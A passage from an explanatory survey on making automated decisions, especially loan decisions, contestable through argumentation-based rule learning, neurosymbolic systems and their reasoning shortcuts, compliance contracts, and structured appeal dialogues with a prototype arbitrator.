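4. It folds Ben's exception into `contrary_a1(X) ← short_history(X)`. This would exclude Cleo, so it adds a second assumption, `a2(X)`, to the rule and memorises `contrary_a2` for Cleo.
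5. It folds Cleo's exception into `contrary_a2(X) ← guarantor(X)`.

The learned policy closely matches the one the bank wrote by hand and avoids one of its flaws. A guarantor cancels only the objection to a short history, so an applicant with a guarantor and no income does not get a loan.

The program could have found a different policy. In step 4, it could have folded Ben's exception into "sufficient income", which is also true of him, and would then have needed different exceptions. With only three applicants, a postcode could have fitted the data as well as a guarantor. The program also gives its assumptions names like `a1`, so a person has to work out that `a1` means roughly "there is no objection to this applicant".

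De Angelis and colleagues compared their assumption-based argumentation (ABA) program with ILASP, another program that learns rules with exceptions. On data about 40 patients with possible urinary disease, the ABA program took 0.04 seconds. ILASP found no solution until the researchers gave it extra concepts for expressing exceptions, and then took about 37 seconds. On 704 autism screenings and 699 breast cancer cases, the ABA program took 23 and 16 seconds, while ILASP did not finish within 15 minutes. The tests did not measure accuracy on new cases.

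A later version, described in *X-ABALearn* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2026), achieved perfect accuracy on new cases from the full urinary dataset of 120 patients. This is weak evidence, because a medical expert invented the data to test an expert system, and simple rules fit them exactly. The later version usually ran out of time on the complete autism and breast cancer datasets.

### When a learned policy allows several answers

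The 2024 ABA program accepts a policy if at least one stable set contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, even if other stable sets don't meet this condition. The 2026 version lets the user choose the semantics, and one of its examples shows how much this choice can matter.

In the example, a court convicted Bob, who was caught in the act, and convicted David and John on the word of a trustworthy witness. It did not convict Mary, because the testimony against her had been obtained unlawfully. Under the background rules, a reliable witness is enough for a conviction, but the rules don't specify which witnesses are reliable. Under stable semantics, the program learns only that people caught in the act are convicted. The right witnesses already count as reliable in one stable set, so no further rules are needed to account for the verdicts. The program then predicts a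 conviction for a new defendant in exactly Mary's position. Under grounded semantics, it also has to learn that trustworthy witnesses are reliable unless their testimony is inadmissible, and it does not predict a conviction.

The program counts a dilemma as a "yes" if some acceptable set fits both the new conclusion and all the old examples. ArgEML would count a dilemma as half a correct prediction. Counting dilemmas as "yes" would help a loan applicant and harm a defendant, although the two cases may have the same logical structure.

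Admissible semantics gave the worst results, with 49% accuracy on the urinary data. An admissible set may leave out arguments that it could defend, so the program can satisfy the negative examples by leaving them out of the set, without learning any exceptions. It then gives every new patient the diagnosis. De Angelis and Proietti (2025), in *Agentified Argumentative Learning*, suggest a better way to deal with open cases. Their program identifies actions that would produce new observations and uses those observations to choose among the acceptable sets.

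### Contesting a learned policy

*Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) extends ABA learning so that users can object to a decision. In the paper's example, a bank has lent to Claudia but not to Bob, who had been on leave. The program has learned to lend to employed people without career breaks and to treat any leave as a break. Jo, who has been on maternity leave, contests her refusal. The program adds an assumption to the rule about leave, records Jo as an exception, and generalises this exception into a rule about maternity leave. The exception then also applies to later applicants who have been on maternity leave, while Bob is still refused.

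Formally, a user contests the policy by asking for a conclusion c when no stable set contains c and all the positive examples but none of the negative ones. De Angelis and colleagues keep the learned rules, make them open to exceptions, and learn only what is missing, rather than adding c to the examples and learning everything again. They prove that this incremental method has a solution exactly when learning from scratch has one.

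The researchers tested both methods on six UCI datasets. For each dataset, the program first learned from 90% of the data and then received ten new examples, one at a time. They drew these examples at random, so many agreed with the policy and gave no reason to contest it. The table's count of learned rules excludes background facts. An example counts as needing new rules if the incremental policy grew when the program received it, and the last column gives the times for those examples only.

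| Dataset | Cases learned from | Rules learned | New examples needing new rules | Time from scratch | Incremental time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary disease | 109 | 6 | 1 of 10 | 0.04 s | 0.01 s |
| Autism screening | 635 | 385 | 5 of 10 | 15 s | 1 s |
| Breast cancer | 616 | 194 | 2 of 10 | 9 s | 0.4 s |
| Chess endgames | 2,877 | 199 | 3 of 10 | 42 s | 1.2–1.7 s |
| Mushrooms | 1,801 | 894 | 3 of 10 | 8–9 min | 11–12 s |
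| Votes in Congress | 210 | 58 | 2 of 10 | 0.7 s | 0.1–0.2 s |

The incremental method was clearly faster and hardly increased the number of rules, so a bank could correct its policy while the applicant waited.

De Angelis and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but their results allow a rough estimate. Sixteen of the 60 new examples needed new rules, so the policies had apparently classified only about three-quarters of the new examples correctly. The sample is small, but ordinary decision trees usually exceed 90% on these datasets. In the autism data, the program had to add a rule for each of the five new positive examples, because none of the earlier corrections was general enough to cover the next one. These corrections were a global form of contestation because they changed the policy, but their effects seem to have been mostly local.

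One possible reason is that the program used a greedy form of folding, which limits the number of arbitrary choices. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) show in *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning* that this form corresponds exactly to a method that decides new cases by comparing them with past ones. Many of the learned rules may therefore describe little more than a single past case.

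The method would not help the applicant whose guarantor the bank failed to record, because it keeps the background facts fixed. If she demanded a loan, the program would search her record for something that distinguished her from refused applicants. The guarantor would not be there, so the program might make an exception for her postcode instead. De Angelis and colleagues plan to let people add facts when they contest a decision. They also postpone dealing with objections to a rule rather than an outcome, and with new demands that contradict an earlier example.

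The program also treats every demand as correct and doesn't require Jo to give reasons. As with machine coaching, the bank would have to decide whose objections may change the policy. The same applies to the chatbot that Felici, De Angelis and colleagues (2025) built to update learned ABA policies with user feedback.

### Decision lists and other rule learners

A bank doesn't need argumentation to learn readable rules with exceptions. A decision list, which the computer scientist Ronald Rivest studied in 1987, is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. The three-rule loan policy becomes a decision list if we reverse its order:

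1. If there is a short history and a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if there is a short history, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if there is a sufficient income, approve.

Programs can learn such decision lists efficiently, with probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees. If a Prudens policy has no chains of rules, a decision list can give the same decisions and be used to compute the same explanations. Argumentation offers more when priorities depend on the context, when two rules should remain unranked, or when one rule uses another's conclusion as a condition.

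FOLD-RM, a program that learns default rules and exceptions, would be the most natural competitor for ABA learning. De Angelis and colleagues left it out of their 2024 tests because it can only learn policies without circular exceptions, which never have more than one stable set. But in their 2026 tests, the policies learned from the three medical datasets had no circular exceptions. A comparison on those datasets would have been fair, and it would have shown whether ABA's additional power is a disadvantage when it isn't needed.

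In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) survey the wider field and find that most experiments use small, simple datasets. Some results are encouraging. For example, a method intended for robots, which learns arguments about which action to take, was faster and more accurate than several other programs that learn step by step. But they also criticise the shortage of available software and user studies. Without user studies, we don't know whether people find learned arguments easier to understand than a decision list.

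### Accuracy, readability and manual work

The experiments don't show that readability always reduces accuracy. In argument-based machine learning, experts' reasons can make rules both more sensible and more accurate. ArgEML was nearly as accurate as a random forest on the patients it classified, but it left more than a fifth of the stroke patients undecided. The contestable ABA policies seem to have misclassified many new cases.

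A policy made of rules can still be hard to read. The mushroom policy has 894 learned rules, almost one for every two mushrooms, yet a single rule about odour correctly classifies more than 98% of the full mushroom dataset. A loan officer would have little chance of checking a policy of that size for unfair rules.

The methods also need different kinds of work from people. In argument-based machine learning, experts have to explain selected cases. ArgEML can run without an expert, but its user has to set targets for errors and dilemmas, limits on rule length, and several other parameters. ArgEML does not always meet these targets. For the stroke data, Prentzas aimed for at most 10% ambiguity, but the training results imply that more than 20% of patients were left in dilemma.

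ABA learning invents its own exceptions, but it needs suitable background facts and a list of the concepts it may define. If the list is too short, there may be no solution. All three methods also need someone to decide which features to record. This is fairly easy for a table of loan applications, but photographs or scanned letters would first need another program to extract the features.

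## Combining a rule policy with a neural network

A bank that receives scanned letters can use a neural network to recognise basic concepts in the scans, such as whether the applicant has a guarantor, and a policy to make decisions from those concepts. Researchers call this combination a neurosymbolic system. *Autodidactic and coachable neural architectures* (Michael, 2023) describes the policy as an explainable layer that sits on top of the network and that people can update through machine coaching. Training the network is the difficult part, because the bank's files contain the scans and the final decisions but usually no record of which concepts each scan shows.

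### What each module does

Tsamoura and Michael (2020), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, present a system called NeuroLog that treats the network and the policy as separate modules. It doesn't matter how either works inside, as long as it provides certain operations:

- *Deduction* computes an output from an input. The network turns a scan into a probability for each concept, and the policy turns concepts into a decision.
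- *Abduction* runs the policy backwards. It starts from a decision and finds the combinations of concepts that would lead to it. The network has no useful counterpart.
- *Induction* is learning. The network adjusts its internal weights, and a policy gains rules. In NeuroLog only the network learns, because an expert supplies a fixed policy.

A small translator connects the modules, for example by passing the most probable value of each concept to the policy as a fact.

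### Training the network from decisions alone

Suppose all applicants in the training data have a sufficient income, so the policy refuses only those with a short credit history and no guarantor. The bank approved one particular applicant. From her scans, the untrained network gives a probability of 0.8 that her history is short and 0.3 that she has a guarantor. Abduction finds three combinations that lead to approval. If we treat the two concepts as independent, their probabilities are:

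| Short history | Guarantor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

The network therefore gives a total probability of 0.44 to the combinations that fit the bank's decision. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of this total: −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82. It would be zero if the network were certain of combinations that lead to approval. This measure is known as the semantic loss. For scans x and a correct decision y, it is

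L = −ln Σ p(c | x), summed over all combinations c from which the policy concludes y.

Training can reduce the loss by raising the probability of a guarantor or lowering that of a short history, and it does both. If the probabilities move to 0.4 and 0.7, the total rises to 0.58 and the loss falls to about 0.54. But if the applicant has both a short history and a guarantor, lowering the probability of a short history is a mistake. The network has to learn from other cases that her history is short. Refusals are more informative, since only one combination leads to them.

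Networks learn by gradient descent, which needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. The sum above changes smoothly, even though the policy itself jumps from refusal to approval. Many earlier systems had to replace their rules with smooth approximations, but NeuroLog can use any policy language that supports deduction and abduction.

One of Tsamoura and Michael's tests used a chess variant on a 3×3 board with a black king and two white pieces. The network received an image of each square, and each training example was labelled only with whether the king was safe, stalemated or mated. The table compares NeuroLog with three earlier systems on this and three other tasks. Each system learned from 3,000 examples. The figures are average accuracy on the final answers and training time in minutes.

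| Task | NeuroLog | DeepProbLog | NeurASP | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in a 2×2 grid of digits | 91.7% (9) | 88.4% (17) | 89.5% (6) | 75.5% (25) |
| Arithmetic with five symbols | 92.2% (15) | Out of time | 18.2% (4) | 6.1% (41) |
| Paths on a 6×6 grid of road signs | 97.2% (43) | Out of time | Out of time | Out of time |
| Chess | 94.1% (60) | Not supported | Out of time | 0.3% (157) |

ABL also uses abduction, but it trains on a single combination per example, often a wrong one when many fit the answer. Tsamoura and Michael also tried keeping only the combinations closest to the network's current output. On the chess task, this reached a final accuracy of 92.7%, similar to that of the full set. After 1,000 training steps, however, its accuracy was only 51.1%, compared with 73.9% for the full set, because an untrained network's output is a poor guide to the right combination.

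Abduction can be slow because deciding whether any suitable combination exists is NP-hard, and counting all of them is even harder. NeuroLog stores the combinations for each answer and reuses them, so a bank with two possible decisions would run abduction only twice for a given policy. If the bank later changed a rule, it could keep the same network, as long as the network had learned the right concepts.

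### Learning the rules and the network together

*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) extends NeuroLog so that the policy is learned too. The method starts with an empty policy and a random network, and improves both by a process modelled on evolution.

Each input is a row of eight handwritten digits, one for each concept. A 1 means the concept is true, and a 2 means it is false. A hidden policy of prioritised rules, without chaining, determines the correct decision for each row. The system receives only the images and the decisions.

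In every generation, one parent system produces a set of offspring with these mutations:

- A *clone* keeps the parent's policy.
- An *addition* puts a new top-priority rule at the end of the policy. The rule's conditions are a random assignment of true or false to all eight concepts. One offspring concludes the positive decision from them and another the negative one.
- A *simplification* adds a copy of the parent's latest rule with one condition left out.

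Each of these policies comes in two versions, one with the parent's network weights and one with random weights. All offspring then train on 20,000 examples for five epochs (complete passes through the data).

Thoma and colleagues measure fitness by comparing each offspring with its parent on 2,000 other cases. An offspring gains a point each time a wrong decision becomes an abstention or a correct decision, or an abstention becomes a correct decision. It loses a point for each change in the opposite direction. They pick the next parent at random from the offspring with positive scores, weighting each by the square of its score. If no score is positive, they pick a random offspring with a score of zero, and if there are none, the one with the highest score. The process stops at 99% correct decisions or after 500 generations.

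The researchers ran this process five times on each of 30 hidden policies. The final systems decided a median of 99.2% of new cases correctly. The mean was 94.4%, with 5.3% wrong decisions and almost no abstentions.

Some runs got stuck for a while, which pulled down the mean. If the conditions of a new rule were all positive or all negative, the network sometimes learned to classify every image as the same digit. The rule then applied to every case, so the system always gave the same decision. If that decision was right for 60% of the cases, few mutations could improve on 60% accuracy. About 15% of the runs were stuck at any one time, though most escaped. One was stuck from generation 3 to generation 21 and passed 99% accuracy at generation 74.

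Thoma and colleagues expected the network to need extra help while the policy was still incomplete, so they added a second loss that rewarded it for preserving enough information to redraw the digits. They compared three settings, including one without this loss, and found no significant difference in how quickly the systems improved, so the decisions alone seem to have been enough to train the network.

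### The computational cost of readable rules

For comparison, Thoma and colleagues trained ordinary networks to predict the decisions directly from the images. These reached a median accuracy above 98% after 100 epochs, although some also failed to learn properly.

They do not quantify the difference in computation, but their description allows a rough estimate. They used five additions per generation. If each produced two offspring, then with the clone, and two choices of weights for each network, a generation had at least 22 networks. Training each for five epochs makes 110 epochs per generation, more than the ordinary network needed in total. The run that took 74 generations would have needed over 8,000 epochs, about 80 times as many as the ordinary network.

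Thoma and colleagues argue that this extra training can be worthwhile in fields such as credit and medicine, where people have to inspect the reasons for a decision. A bank might accept it because it trains a system once and uses it many times. But these policies had only eight concepts and the images were simple, so a real lending policy could need far more training. A bank could avoid most of the extra training if its loan officers wrote or coached the rules and it trained only the network.

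The rules are also less useful if their terms do not mean what they appear to mean. Thoma and colleagues report how often the decisions were correct, but not how often the network recognised the digits. If the network mistook every 1 for a 2 and every 2 for a 1, the decisions could still all be correct, provided the learned policy had all its conditions reversed. Anyone who read that policy without testing the network would misunderstand every rule.

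### Right decisions from the wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a neurosymbolic system makes correct decisions that comply with its rules, even though its network has learned the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the network confuses the two, the car still stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation cites a red light that isn't there. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

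The loan policy allows a shortcut too. Suppose the network reports a short history whenever there is no guarantor, and a guarantor whenever the history is long:

| What is true of the applicant | What the network reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, no guarantor | Short history, no guarantor | Refuse |
| Short history, guarantor | Long history, no guarantor | Approve |
| Long history, no guarantor | Short history, guarantor | Approve |
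| Long history, guarantor | Long history, guarantor | Approve |

Every decision is correct, so the loss can be zero and more examples of the same kind would not help. In general, let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts the network outputs, and β the policy. There is a shortcut if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination of concepts in the training data but α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible combination.

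Only approved applicants get a false explanation here. An applicant with a long history might be told that her guarantor made up for her short history, but she has little reason to complain because she got the loan. If the bank checked explanations only when refused applicants objected, it could miss the problem for years.

The shortcut becomes harmful when the rules change. Suppose a consumer group persuades the bank to drop the rule on guarantors because it favours people with wealthy relatives. The remaining rules refuse anyone with a short history, and the network classifies everyone without a guarantor as having one. The bank would then refuse people with long histories and no guarantor, and lend to people with short histories and a guarantor, which is the opposite of what the group asked for. Global contestability therefore depends on whether the network has learned the intended concepts,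 as well as on the rules.

### How common shortcuts are

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. It scored both their answers and their recognition of the digits with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules from the start, scored 0.99 on the answers but only 0.43 on the digits. Five systems that also had to learn the rules scored 0.90 to 0.99 on the answers and 0.07 to 0.49 on the digits. Some had merged many digits into a few concepts, which is enough to tell odd from even.

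Learning the rules makes the problem much worse because the rules can adapt to the wrong concepts. With only the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rules are fixed and about 100,000 when the rules are learned. They did not test the evolutionary method, but it also learns rules and concepts together. Their count leaves out cases like the swapped 1s and 2s, where a person can recover the intended policy by renaming the concepts, which does not work when the network has merged digits.

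Training does not always produce shortcuts. DeepProbLog scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the digits when the task was to give the exact sum and the network read each digit separately. If the training data are varied enough, the exact sum rules out every wrong reading of the digits.

### Making the network learn the intended concepts

A bank can check for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether a given set of rules allows any.

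The easiest remedy is often to process each part of the input separately. If the network gets only the credit report when it classifies the history, and only the guarantor's letter when it detects a guarantor, it can't swap the two concepts. In the loan example, this removes every shortcut as long as the training data include all four kinds of applicant. If no applicant in the data has both a short history and a guarantor, the network could ignore guarantors without making a mistake. Separate processing also fails for some rules. If a decision depends only on whether two images show the same digit, and the digits are always 0 or 1, the network can still swap 0 and 1.

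People can also label the concepts directly, for instance by marking which letters name a guarantor. This is the most reliable approach, but it takes work, and in the worst case people have to label every possible combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the work by comparing each new input with a few labelled examples of every concept. It reports clear improvements even on real driving images. But according to Marconato and colleagues, neither ordinary concept labels nor this method has removed all shortcuts on the driving data.

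When a system also learns its rules, labelled concepts may not be enough. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a system on the odd-or-even task without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. It scored 0.01 without extra labels and 0.40 with labels for all the digits. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the rules on the correct digits and answers.

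Another option is to add background knowledge. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) gives unlikely combinations of concepts less weight during training. For example, a traffic light should not be red and green at once. A hard rule would give this combination a weight of zero, while the paper's soft rule multiplies its weight by e^(−βλ), where λ is the importance of the rule and β is the overall strength of the background knowledge.

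The bank would need knowledge that distinguishes the intended concepts from the swapped ones. Suppose 5% of applicants have a short history and a guarantor, and 60% have a long history and no guarantor. A soft rule against the first combination would conflict with 5% of cases under the intended reading and 60% under the swapped one, so it would favour the intended reading. A hard rule against the same combination would stop the network from recognising the applicants for whom the bank wrote its guarantor rule. A soft rule against guarantors for people with long histories wouldn't help, because the swap doesn't affect that group. Even a well-chosen soft rule has to take effect early in training. Song and Hoehndorf show that once a network is completely certain of a shortcut, their training objective no longer favours the intended concepts.

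If some shortcuts remain, the bank can try to detect them. A method called bears trains several networks and encourages them to learn different concepts that all fit the decisions. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. Where the networks disagree about a concept, the decisions do not determine its meaning. The bank could then withhold explanations that depend on that concept, or ask staff to label more examples of it.

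### The opaque step

Even if the network has learned the right concepts, the way it recognises them remains opaque. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that the explanations are faithful to the reasoning with rules but do not show how the network arrived at its concepts. An applicant could learn that the bank refused her because the network found no guarantor in her letter, but not whether this was due to a poor scan, unusual wording or something irrelevant, such as the letterhead. Researchers can study the network's internal computations only with separate methods, and the policy does not help with this.

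She is still better off than with a black box that gives only a decision. She can compare the reported concept with her letter, and a loan officer can check whether the concept is correct without understanding the network. Marra and colleagues note that people can correct a concept to improve a prediction, and that developers may be able to use the correction to retrain the network.

Correcting her record would fix only her case. A new rule about guarantors would not make the network read letters better, and the bank would have to test a retrained network to see whether it still misread similar letters. If the network often missed guarantors in letters written in a foreign language, each applicant would see only her own misread letter, and the rules would look fair to everyone. To find the pattern, someone would have to run the network on many letters that people had already read.

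## Contesting a black-box decision through a structured dialogue

A bank that already uses a black box may not want to rebuild its system around a policy. It can still publish a policy as a standard that its decisions have to meet, whatever produces them. An applicant then contests a refusal by arguing that it breaks the standard, and the bank has to defend the refusal.

### A contract for checking decisions

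In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) point out that explanation methods show how a system reached a decision but not whether it followed the relevant laws and regulations. They propose giving every contestable system a compliance contract, a formal list of constraints on the system and each of its components. When someone contests a decision, a person or a program checks whether it satisfied the contract.

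One example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after the competing airline Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority did not accept this excuse, but it cleared Lufthansa because the cheaper seats were nearly sold out and prices in each fare class were comparable to those of earlier years.

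An organisation would draw up its contract in three stages:

1. *Norm management.* Lawyers and developers list the laws and standards that apply and turn them into norms that one can check. "Comparable to previous years' prices" might become "within 30% of the average price for the same fare class, route and day over the past five years".
2. *Formalisation.* Developers write the norms in a rule language, so that a program can detect violations.
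3. *Negotiation and validation.* Managers, developers and legal experts discuss whether the norms capture the law, if possible together with users and regulators.

If a regulator approves the contract, proof that the organisation kept to it is enough to dismiss a complaint. The first stage therefore matters a lot. A limit of 10% would be as easy to check as one of 30%, and would catch many price rises that the higher limit allows.

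A lending contract could include the norm that the bank may refuse someone for a short credit history only if staff have asked about a guarantor. To check this, an investigator needs a record of whether they asked. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that organisations store the inputs, the relevant events and the version of the system that made the decision, since a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time someone complains. Where privacy rules or technical limits prevent this, an investigator can still find some violations by running the decision again, but that would not reveal what the staff had asked. *Record Sufficiency* notes that even a complete record does not give anyone a right to contest a decision or a procedure for doing so.

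The bank could also check every decision and block those that break the contract. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect this to be slow and expensive, and suggest that it may be cheaper to check only contested decisions and pay the penalties for any violations. Checking only contested decisions favours the bank, because many people never complain. The researchers did not implement their proposal, which they expect to work best where regulations are clear and depend little on the outside world.

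### Questioning the system about similar cases

*Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) describes how a dialogue between two programs can show whether a system treats similar people alike, which checking a single decision cannot do. The "investigator" derives topics from the policy. The "suspect" is wrapped around the black box, runs it on relevant inputs and describes the outputs in the policy's terms. The investigator opens a topic, the suspect asserts all its arguments on that topic, and both close the dialogue.

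Each argument is a pair ⟨x, c⟩, where x is an input and c is a description, such as "refused". Two arguments attack each other if their inputs are similar but their descriptions differ. For example, if a bank lent to one applicant with a guarantor and refused an almost identical applicant, the two decisions would attack each other. The investigator then applies one of Dung's semantics to the graph of arguments and attacks, instead of counting how often the system followed the policy.

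One test of this dialogue used a system that recommends ten films to a user who has chosen one. Independent action films directed by women are rare in the system's data, so recommendations based on them might be poor. The policy requires these recommendations to cover at least ten genres. The investigator generates seven topics from the chosen film's three features, one for each feature and each combination of features.

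The published results cover one topic, films directed by women, with ten arguments. Three of the arguments had no attackers, so they formed the grounded set. The graph also had four stable sets. One argument for high variety appeared in all four and another in only one, so the researchers consider the system's behaviour well established for the film in the first argument but not for the film in the second.

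The paper does not report whether the system met the policy, and its formal test would be a poor way to find out. A description passes the strict version of the test if every acceptable set contains at least one argument for it. Suppose a bank refused every applicant with a guarantor except one, who resembled none of the others. Nothing would attack the argument from her approval, so "approved" would pass. The individual attacks are more useful than the overall verdict because they show an auditor pairs of similar people whom the bank treated differently.

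The method requires someone who can construct suitable inputs, run the system on them and describe the outputs in the policy's terms. A regulator may be able to do this, but a loan applicant usually can't.

### The parties and the grounds for a challenge

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, bring the affected person into the dialogue. They treat both the algorithm and the organisation that uses it as a black box, so the procedure relies only on inputs and outputs. It has three kinds of party:

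- The *beneficiary* is the person whom the decision affects. She has the right to appeal. (The name is an odd one for somebody who has just lost a loan.)
- The *representative* answers for the algorithm and is responsible for changing it.
- *Third parties*, such as regulators, may audit it.

An appeal identifies the beneficiary, the representative, the context and the basis of the challenge. It also specifies the input, the algorithm and the output, any of which the beneficiary can challenge. She might say that the input is inaccurate or irrelevant, that the algorithm is unfair, inconsistent or contrary to the policy, or that the output is wrong.

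The representative must then justify the decision as well as explain it. If the bank considered her age, for instance, the representative would have to add that the bank's policy requires applicants to be of legal age and to finish repaying before they retire.

Dignum and colleagues list seven grounds on which a beneficiary can object. In a dispute over a loan, they might look like this:

| Ground | Example |
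|---|---|
| Values | It is unfair to penalise people for having recently moved to the country. |
| Norms | You have just lent to other people in my income bracket. |
| Factual error | You say I have no guarantor, but here is the signed promise. |
| Instantiation error | You applied the rule for business loans to a personal loan. |
| Misplaced "counts as" | You counted my adult children as dependants. |
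| Similarity | You lent to someone with the same characteristics as me. |
| Counterexample | You say only a credit history can show that I pay my debts, but my rent payments show it too. |

The list is illustrative, and the context of the decision determines which grounds are allowed. Some grounds overlap; the example for norms, from Dignum and colleagues, could equally be an argument from similarity. The overlap causes no trouble in the procedure, which represents every argument as a premise and a conclusion in a formal language that both parties have agreed on.

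### Suppositions, associations and perceptions

A dialogue has three types of argument. A *supposition* states a conclusion without evidence, as when the bank says the application should be refused. The other party can dispute it by supposing the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The parties can therefore leave a claim unsupported until somebody questions it.

An *association* links premises to a conclusion, for example "your credit history is short, so we refuse". The party presenting it also supposes that its premises are true. The other party can dispute those premises or present a stronger association for a conflicting conclusion. An explicit exception in the policy may determine which association is stronger, but the parties can also argue about this.

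A *perception* rests on a fact in the input that the system used, such as the date of birth on an identity card. It can be disputed if the input was wrong or the system misread it. Perceptions are generally the strongest arguments and suppositions the weakest. The strength of other arguments depends on the context.

The representative begins by supporting the decision d, and the parties then take turns. Let Aₜ be the set of all arguments put forward through turn t. Each of the representative's arguments must restore support for d, and each of the beneficiary's must remove it, so Aₜ supports d when t is odd and does not when t is even. The dialogue ends when a party cannot make the required argument. The appeal succeeds if that party is the representative and fails if it is the beneficiary.

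The dialogues that could arise from an appeal form a tree. The contested decision is at the root, each branch is one dialogue, and each end point can have obligations and permissions that follow from the result. Dignum and colleagues leave the technical details to Michael's *Explanatory Compliance* (2024). They also cite it for the idea that a justification is an explanation that complies with the norms, laws and standards that apply to the system.

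### Proving that there is a guarantor

Suppose the bank has published the three-rule loan policy, and the applicant whose guarantor it failed to record appeals against her refusal.

1. The bank supposes that it should refuse the loan.
2. The applicant supposes that it should not. The two suppositions are equally strong, so the refusal has lost its support.
3. The bank argues that her credit history is short and that this is a reason to refuse. The refusal has support again.
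4. She replies that the policy favours applicants who have both a short history and a guarantor, and supposes that she has one. The policy ranks this rule above the bank's, so the refusal loses its support.
5. The bank supposes that she has no guarantor. Neither supposition about the guarantor now prevails, her rule no longer applies, and the refusal stands.
6. She produces the guarantor's signed promise. This is a perception, so it defeats the bank's supposition.

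If the bank has no reply, she wins her appeal. The blank field in the bank's record proves nothing, so the bank could not have made a stronger argument at step 5. But if a clerk had entered "no guarantor", the two perceptions would conflict, and she would win only if the context ranked her document above the clerk's entry.

She could make her argument at step 4 only because she had read the policy. An applicant who knew nothing about the guarantor rule might have stopped after step 3.

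### Disputing a rule

Now suppose the applicant has no guarantor but has paid her rent on time for ten years, and that the policy does not mention rent. The bank again cites her short credit history. She replies that her rent record is a reason to approve the loan, and she can prove the payments with bank statements. The statements don't show whether this record should outweigh a short credit history.

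The parties therefore have to argue about which of the two rules is stronger. She might cite a principle the bank has published, such as a promise to judge applicants by the best available evidence that they will repay. If the agreed context ranks this principle above the individual lending rules, she can win. If it allows only the exceptions already written into the policy, she loses, however good her argument is. If it contains no relevant ranking, the procedure gives no result and a person has to decide. The outcome here depends on what someone put into the context before the dispute began, whereas in the guarantor case it depended on the evidence.

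The consequences of winning also differ. After the guarantor dialogue, the bank could be obliged to correct the applicant's record and decide again. After the rent dialogue, it should also have to review the rule. Dignum and colleagues associate appeals with local changes and audits with global ones, so an appeal alone might get the applicant her loan while the next person with a good rent record is still refused. The bank could prevent this by adding an obligation to audit the rule at the point in the tree where the rent dialogue ends.

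How a successful appeal should create obligations is still an open question. Dignum and colleagues build on work by Hans Weigand and Frank Dignum, in which communication creates obligations. If an employer has the authority to assign a task, asking an employee to do it creates an obligation to do it. An applicant who asks "why?" could similarly oblige the bank to answer, if the law or the bank's own rules gave her the authority to ask.

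### An automated arbitrator

In 2024, Ioannou and Michael built a prototype arbitrator, which Dignum and colleagues describe as an implementation of the procedure. It uses Prudens and gives each argument a numerical strength: 0 for suppositions, 11 to 19 for associations and 21 to 28 for perceptions. After every turn, the program adds the new arguments to a policy and computes whether the refusal still follows.

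The prototype handles one scripted dispute with twelve turns. A bank officer says the applicant has a low credit score and high caregiving obligations. The applicant replies that she is a good existing customer, which overturns the refusal until the officer points out that her balance has been low for more than a year. She then asks about the score, and when the officer says it is 582, she corrects this to 590. Now neither the refusal nor its opposite follows, so the officer has to provide more support and notes that 590 is still below the threshold of 600. Finally, she asks why her caregiving obligations count as high. The officer answers that she is a woman with two children, and she objects that gender should not determine caregiving obligations.

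Her last objection removes the remaining support for the refusal. Unless the officer finds another argument, the arbitrator dismisses the refusal as unjustified, even though no one has shown that she should get the loan. This puts the burden of persuasion on the bank, which is reasonable because the bank knows far more about the decision. It also means that a successful appeal may lead only to a new decision on her application.

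In the first version of the prototype, each sentence in the script corresponds to a fixed set of Prudens rules. Ioannou and Michael then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to match freely worded sentences to the closest available rules. They report highly consistent results but give no figures. Newer models would probably match sentences better, but an applicant still could not introduce an argument the designers left out. Ioannou and Michael plan to allow new arguments in later versions.

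The arbitrator also needs the relative strength of all conflicting arguments from the start. It accepts a score of 590 over one of 582 because the designers gave the first a strength of 28 and the second 27. In a real dispute, somebody would have to examine the evidence. Ioannou and Michael assume that the arbitrator can check factual claims or that the parties must submit proof. The prototype therefore shows that Prudens can keep track of a dispute, but not that it can settle one unless somebody has entered the answer in advance. Because the dispute was scripted, it also doesn't show whether real applicants could use the system or would consider its verdicts fair.

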